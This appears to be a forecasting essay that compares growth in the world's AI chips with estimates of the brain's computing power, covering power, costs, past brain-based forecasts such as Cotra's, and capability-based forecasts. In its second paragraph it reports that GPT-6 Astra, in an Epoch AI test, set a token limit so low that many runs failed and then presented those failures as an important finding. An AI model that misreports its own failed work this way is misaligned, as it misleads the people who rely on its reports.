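With 90 per cent of the job automated, more than 6.9 million of the digital workers would be idle. Most of the increase in output comes from automating the last tenth, so a headcount that is far too high one year could be nearly right soon afterwards.

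Current models still leave a lot for people to do. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AIs tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and marked the results by the standards they use for employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22 per cent of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of the AIs' work if an employee had handed it in.

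Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65 per cent doesn't mean that AI can do 65 per cent of the work, since the models may have met the easier requirements. People also have to find the mistakes. If checking AI's share of a job took a tenth of the time that doing it would have taken, staff with 65 per cent of their work automated would spend

35% + 6.5% = 41.5%

of the original time on each job, and could turn out at most 2.4 times as much, instead of 2.9.

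Output statistics can overstate gains in productivity. METR notes that Anthropic's staff merged eight times as many lines of code with Claude Mythos Preview, but estimated their productivity gain at about four times. METR recommends a great deal of caution even about the lower figure.

The newest models have the same problem. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither model met Epoch AI's standard for employees. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but notes that most jobs involve many tasks besides using a computer.

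The objection doesn't apply to a task that AI can do from start to finish. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making a basic chart, from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. For charts like these, dividing the number an AI makes in a day by the number a person makes in a day gives a reasonable count of workers.

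## When hardware could match groups of people

Counting output works only for tasks that an AI can already do. For other tasks, some forecasters ask when the world will have enough chips to match a given number of human brains. They need to know how many chips there are, how fast the number is growing and how much computing power is equivalent to a brain. Researchers know much less about the brain equivalent than about the number of chips and its growth.

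### How many chips there are

In January 2026 Epoch AI counted over 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide, which needed over 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) updates this count, estimating that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million of these were running, if installation takes three months. OpenAI had 1.74 million, and Epoch AI's median estimates for the other labs are 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. Together, the five labs used less than two fifths of the running chips.

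Estimates of growth in AI computing capacity differ because some measure all existing chips and others only new ones. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That period includes 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush to buy chips and new capacity grew about sixfold. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total will soon grow at about the same rate, because older chips will make up a shrinking share of it. The calculations below therefore assume 2.5-fold annual growth, which gives about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026.

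Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth is slowing further, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, called Rubin. Other manufacturers have sped up. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025. You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65 per cent more chips than in the quarter before but twice as much computing power, because the newer chips were more powerful.

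Forecasters have predicted these totals fairly well. In early 2025, AI 2027 projected 2.25-fold annual growth, from 10 million H100-equivalents at the time to 100 million at the end of 2027. Epoch AI's figures imply a lower starting point of about 7 million but faster growth, which would give a similar total of 125 million.

### Enough chips for everybody's brain

If the number of chips grows by the same factor every year, the time until there are enough is

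years = log(chips needed ÷ chips now) ÷ log(yearly growth).

There are about 8.2 billion people. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, one H100 running at full speed at 16 bits matches one person, so matching everybody takes 8.2 billion H100-equivalents, or 410 times the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. That takes

log(410) ÷ log(2.5) ≈ 6.6 years,

which is mid-2032. The table gives the dates for other estimates of the brain and other rates of growth:

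| FLOP/s per brain | H100-equivalents needed | Growing 2.5-fold a year | Growing 3.3-fold a year | Spending flat after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 82 million | Mid-2027 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
| 10^15 | 8.2 billion | Mid-2032 | Early 2031 | Mid-2042 |
| 10^17 | 820 billion | Mid-2037 | Late 2034 | End of 2059 |

In the last column, chip sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026. After that, buyers spend the same amount every year, and that amount buys 30 per cent more computing power each year, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the historical rate. The column also assumes that chips never wear out, so its later dates are too early.

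With 2.5-fold growth, each factor of ten in the brain estimate moves the date by two and a half years, so Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 covers ten years. Small errors in the number of chips matter much less. Starting from 15 million instead of 20 million would delay each date by about four months. Running the chips at a third of their peak speed would delay it by 14 months, and using 8-bit arithmetic would bring it forward by nine months.

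### Power, factories, memory and money

The mid-2027 date depends on growth continuing at the present rate for only about another year and a half, while the dates in the 2030s depend on it continuing for many years, and several things could stop that growth.

Electricity is one possible limit. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Based on Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's chips, that is about 1,900 watts per H100-equivalent in 2023 and 1,100 in 2025, so computing power per watt grew by about a third every year. If efficiency keeps improving at that rate, 8.2 billion H100-equivalents in mid-2032 will need about 170 watts each, or 1.4 terawatts in total. The world's power stations now produce about 3.5 terawatts on average, so the chips would use 40 per cent of today's supply.

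The International Energy Agency expects much less growth in power demand than this. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the agency forecasts an increase roughly equal to Great Britain's consumption, and that it finds power production and distribution are barely keeping up with AI. If the power available to AI doubled over four years and chips became a third more efficient each year, computing power would grow about sixfold, compared with 39-fold if it grew by a factor of 2.5 each year. At the slower rate, computing power wouldn't match everybody's brains, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, until about the end of 2037, more than five years later than at the faster rate. So either the agency's forecast is much too low or chip sales will have to slow down.

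Factory capacity and memory supply limit how many chips manufacturers can make in the next few years. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, said in January that it would spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and its customers still wanted more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Memory has become so scarce that its price rose 80 to 100 per cent in one quarter, according to analysts cited by Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. Demand seems less likely to limit production. Sevilla estimates that demand for tokens is growing roughly tenfold a year at current prices, while the world's capacity to produce them is growing about 3.4-fold.

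Money may be the hardest limit to get around. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1 per cent of the world's economic output. The largest cloud companies have increased their spending by about 70 per cent a year. If total spending kept rising at that rate, it would reach

$1 trillion × 1.7^6 ≈ $24 trillion

in 2032, about a fifth of everything the world now produces. The companies can't pay for much more growth out of their current earnings. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

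Epoch AI argues that computing power can keep growing this fast only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy. Nobody could afford 8.2 billion H100-equivalents by mid-2032 unless AI were already doing a large share of the world's work, so using that date to predict when AI will become that capable is partly circular.

A single lab's computing power can grow faster than the world's total for a while if the lab takes a larger share of it. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If it kept quadrupling every year while the world's total grew 2.5-fold a year, OpenAI would be using every AI chip in the world by early 2031, so the two trends can't both continue past then.

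### Most of the world's intellectual capacity by 2028

At a summit in India in February 2026, Sam Altman said that more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them by the end of 2028. He made this conditional on early versions of superintelligence arriving within a couple of years. We can still check whether there would be enough hardware. With 2.5-fold growth, the world will have

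20 million × 2.5^3 ≈ 312 million

H100-equivalents at the end of 2028. For these to match 8.2 billion brains, one brain must be equivalent to no more than

(312 × 10^6 × 10^15) ÷ (8.2 × 10^9) ≈ 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

With 3.3-fold growth, the limit rises to about 9 × 10^13. Chip Briefing reports that *The New York Times* expected about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028. If those are H100-equivalents, the limit falls to 2.4 × 10^13. That forecast is probably too low, because it started from 20 million in July 2026, and Epoch AI's estimate had already reached that number seven months earlier.

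All these limits are near the bottom of Carlsmith's range. At the middle estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, data centres would have only about 4 per cent of the computing power of the world's brains. Byrnes considers even 10^14 FLOP/s generous, so he would have no hardware-based objection to Altman's date.

Altman's claim looks more plausible if capacity means work rather than brain computation. Epoch AI's count for 2025 comes to about 15 digital workers for each H100-equivalent that OpenAI used to run models. At that rate, 312 million H100-equivalents would provide about 4.5 billion digital workers, compared with roughly 3.7 billion people in the world's labour force. But those digital workers could do only what GPT-5 could do, and the total assumes that every chip would run models for customers. Altman could therefore be right about the volume of routine thinking even if people still did most of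 the work that was hard for AI.

### A research field's worth of chips

Smaller groups need far less hardware. Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence, for example, could require an AI to outdo ten years' work by 30,000 experts in a single year. The AI would have to replace

30,000 × 10 = 300,000

years of one person's work in a year, which is at most 300,000 brain-equivalents. (The experts also sleep and take weekends, so counting only their working hours would reduce this to about 70,000.) OpenAI had 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, which was already enough at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain. If the copies had to be on one site to work together, Anthropic and Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, reached about 300,000 in June 2025, according to Epoch AI. The 100,000 chips in the first section's imaginary data centre would have tied the world record in September 2024.

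The table gives the dates when the world's chips match three groups. It assumes 2.5-fold growth after 2025 and uses Epoch AI's records of sales for earlier years:

| Group | At 10^13 FLOP/s per brain | At 10^15 | At 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 experts, doing ten years' work in one | 2022 or earlier | Early 2023 | Mid-2026 |
| The world's 30 million or so software engineers | Early 2023 | Mid-2026 | Mid-2031 |
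| All 8.2 billion people | Mid-2027 | Mid-2032 | Mid-2037 |

Countries would reach these points at different times. Stewart reports that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. If those shares stay the same and each brain is counted as 10^15 FLOP/s, the computing power of America's chips will match that of its 340 million people in mid-2029, and China's will match that of its 1.4 billion people in early 2033.

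By the middle estimate, the world had enough hardware to replace a research field in early 2023, around the time OpenAI released GPT-4. But GPT-4 couldn't do a field's work, however many copies people ran. By 2026 AI could do so for at least some problems, since OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which mathematicians had worked on for generations. AI developers spent the roughly three years in between training better models and teaching them to reason and use tools, and nobody could have calculated from the number of chips how long this would take.

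### Adding better algorithms

One way to include such improvements is to count effective compute instead of chips. Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. It multiplies 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for more spending and 3 for better algorithms:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which it rounds down to 10. The first two factors are physical computation, and together they give 3.75. This is close to the fourfold yearly growth of the largest training runs over the past decade. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* now gives a rate of fivefold a year for leading language models.

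If the factor of 3 also applied to the number of brain-equivalents, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold a year, combining 2.5-fold growth in the world's chips with a threefold improvement in algorithms. Chips would then match all human brains, at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, by the end of 2028, Altman's date, instead of mid-2032.

That is usually double counting. The estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s already assumes software that uses computation as well as the brain does. Suppose that for some job today's best AI needs 100 times as much computation as a brain. At a threefold improvement each year, its algorithms will take

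log(100) ÷ log(3) ≈ 4.2 years

to catch up with the brain. Until then, better algorithms only bring the AI closer to the efficiency that the count assumed from the start. Any later improvement would let one chip do the work of more than one brain, and it would be right to include it.

A forecast that starts from a measured AI avoids double counting. Epoch AI's median estimate is that GPT-5 used about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s for each digital worker. If a new algorithm does the same work with a third of the computation, the same chips support three times as many workers. But the factor of 3 isn't quite right here, because it describes how much less computation developers need to train a model of a given ability. The cost of running such a model has fallen faster, though cheaper chips account for part of that.

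### Four forecasts based on the brain

Some AI forecasts based on estimates of the brain are now old enough to check. The most detailed forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and when somebody would be willing to pay for that computation.

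| Forecast | Assumption about the brain | Predicted date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 calculations a second | Cheap computers match a brain in the 2020s | A $1,600 gaming card passed 10^14 in 2022 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 calculations a second | A $1,000 computer matches a brain in 2023 | Such a computer was about 100 times too slow |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14 to 10^17 operations a second | The fastest supercomputer passes 10^14 in 2004–2008 and 10^17 in 2015–2024; superintelligence by about 2033 | Supercomputers passed 10^14 in 2005 and 10^17 in 2018; the last date is still to come |
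| Cotra, 2020 | 10^15 FLOP/s, with 10^16 for an AI because its software would be less efficient | Even odds of transformative AI by about 2050 | Cotra moved the date to 2040 in 2022 |

The hardware forecasts were good. Bostrom got both of his ranges right from a simple assumption that computing power would double every 12 to 18 months. Moravec and Kurzweil reached opposite results mainly because they disagreed about the brain. The gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, performs about 1.6 × 10^14 operations a second at 16 bits, which is more than Moravec's estimate for a brain and less than a hundredth of Kurzweil's. (Kurzweil's date of 2050 for matching all human brains also refers to what $1,000 will buy, so it doesn't conflict with 2032 for all the world's chips together.)

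These successes did little to help people predict when AI would become capable. When the supercomputer Summit passed the top of Bostrom's range in 2018, the best language models could barely write a coherent page. Bostrom had allowed extra time after the hardware arrived for developing the software. But the length of that extra time was a judgement about software research, and a better estimate of the brain's computing power wouldn't have improved it.

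Kurzweil's forecast of AI's abilities was more accurate than his forecast of hardware. He expected a machine to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, by 2029. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges who chatted with GPT-4.5 and a real person for five minutes took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. Kurzweil meant a much longer and harder test, so this doesn't settle his prediction, but AI came close to fulfilling it years before $1,000 would buy the computing power he thought it needed. GPT-4.5 ran on data-centre chips that cost far more than that, and building it depended on methods that his calculation didn't include.

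In Cotra's forecast, the brain estimate mattered less than the amount of training. One of her possibilities was that an AI needs about as much computation to learn as a person's brain performs while growing up. At 10^15 FLOP/s for about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, that is

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP.

Training Google's language model PaLM in 2022 took more computation than a human lifetime of thinking, which is about 10^24 FLOP. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, or roughly 940 lifetimes, the highest estimate in a database that Our World in Data presents. Cotra correctly gave little weight to the possibility that a single lifetime's worth of computation would produce transformative AI.

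At the other extreme, AI might need as much computation as all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history performed, which Cotra put at about 10^41 FLOP. Even if training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they wouldn't reach that until about 2046. The two possibilities are 17 orders of magnitude apart, while Carlsmith's range for the brain covers four, so knowing the brain's computing power exactly would have left most of the uncertainty in Cotra's forecast.

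Cotra avoided the double counting described above by starting from the algorithms of 2020 rather than an ideal program as good as the brain. She estimated how much computation training would take with those algorithms, then reduced that amount to account for expected improvements.

### Forecasts based on what AI can do

Recent forecasters rely much more on what AI has already done. In the AI Futures Project's latest update, from November 2026, every forecaster thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed its development a lot. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one lab.

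A forecast of this kind requires a measure of AI's ability, a trend and a judgement about how much further the trend has to go, but not an estimate of the brain's computing power. On Epoch AI's capability index, for instance, the best model's score has risen by about 14 points a year since models began reasoning at length. Stewart reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, 5 points above the previous record and above the earlier trend, but warns that this is only one data point.

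Forecasts based on AI's abilities are also easier to correct. If AI stops improving, or turns out not to speed up research, forecasters will know within months. By contrast, the world's chips may have passed 300,000 brain-equivalents in early 2023, and nobody could have confirmed it by looking at what AI did.

This responsiveness also makes the forecasts unstable. Before the November update, even the AI Futures Project author with the earliest date gave only a 50% chance that AI would replace the best researchers before 2029. Such a large change within a few months suggests that the new dates could move again. Evidence from one lab may not apply elsewhere, and a model that speeds up well-defined work might still be poor at choosing what to study. Still, these forecasters are extrapolating from AI that has already sped up some research, which is much closer to what they want to predict than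 a count of operations is.

They still have to forecast hardware, because it affects how quickly researchers can run experiments and how many copies of a new model can work at once. If AI replaces the best researchers by the end of 2027, it will do so when the world has about 125 million H100-equivalents. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, that matches the computing power of 1.5 per cent of humanity's brains, and mid-2032 will still be more than four years away.
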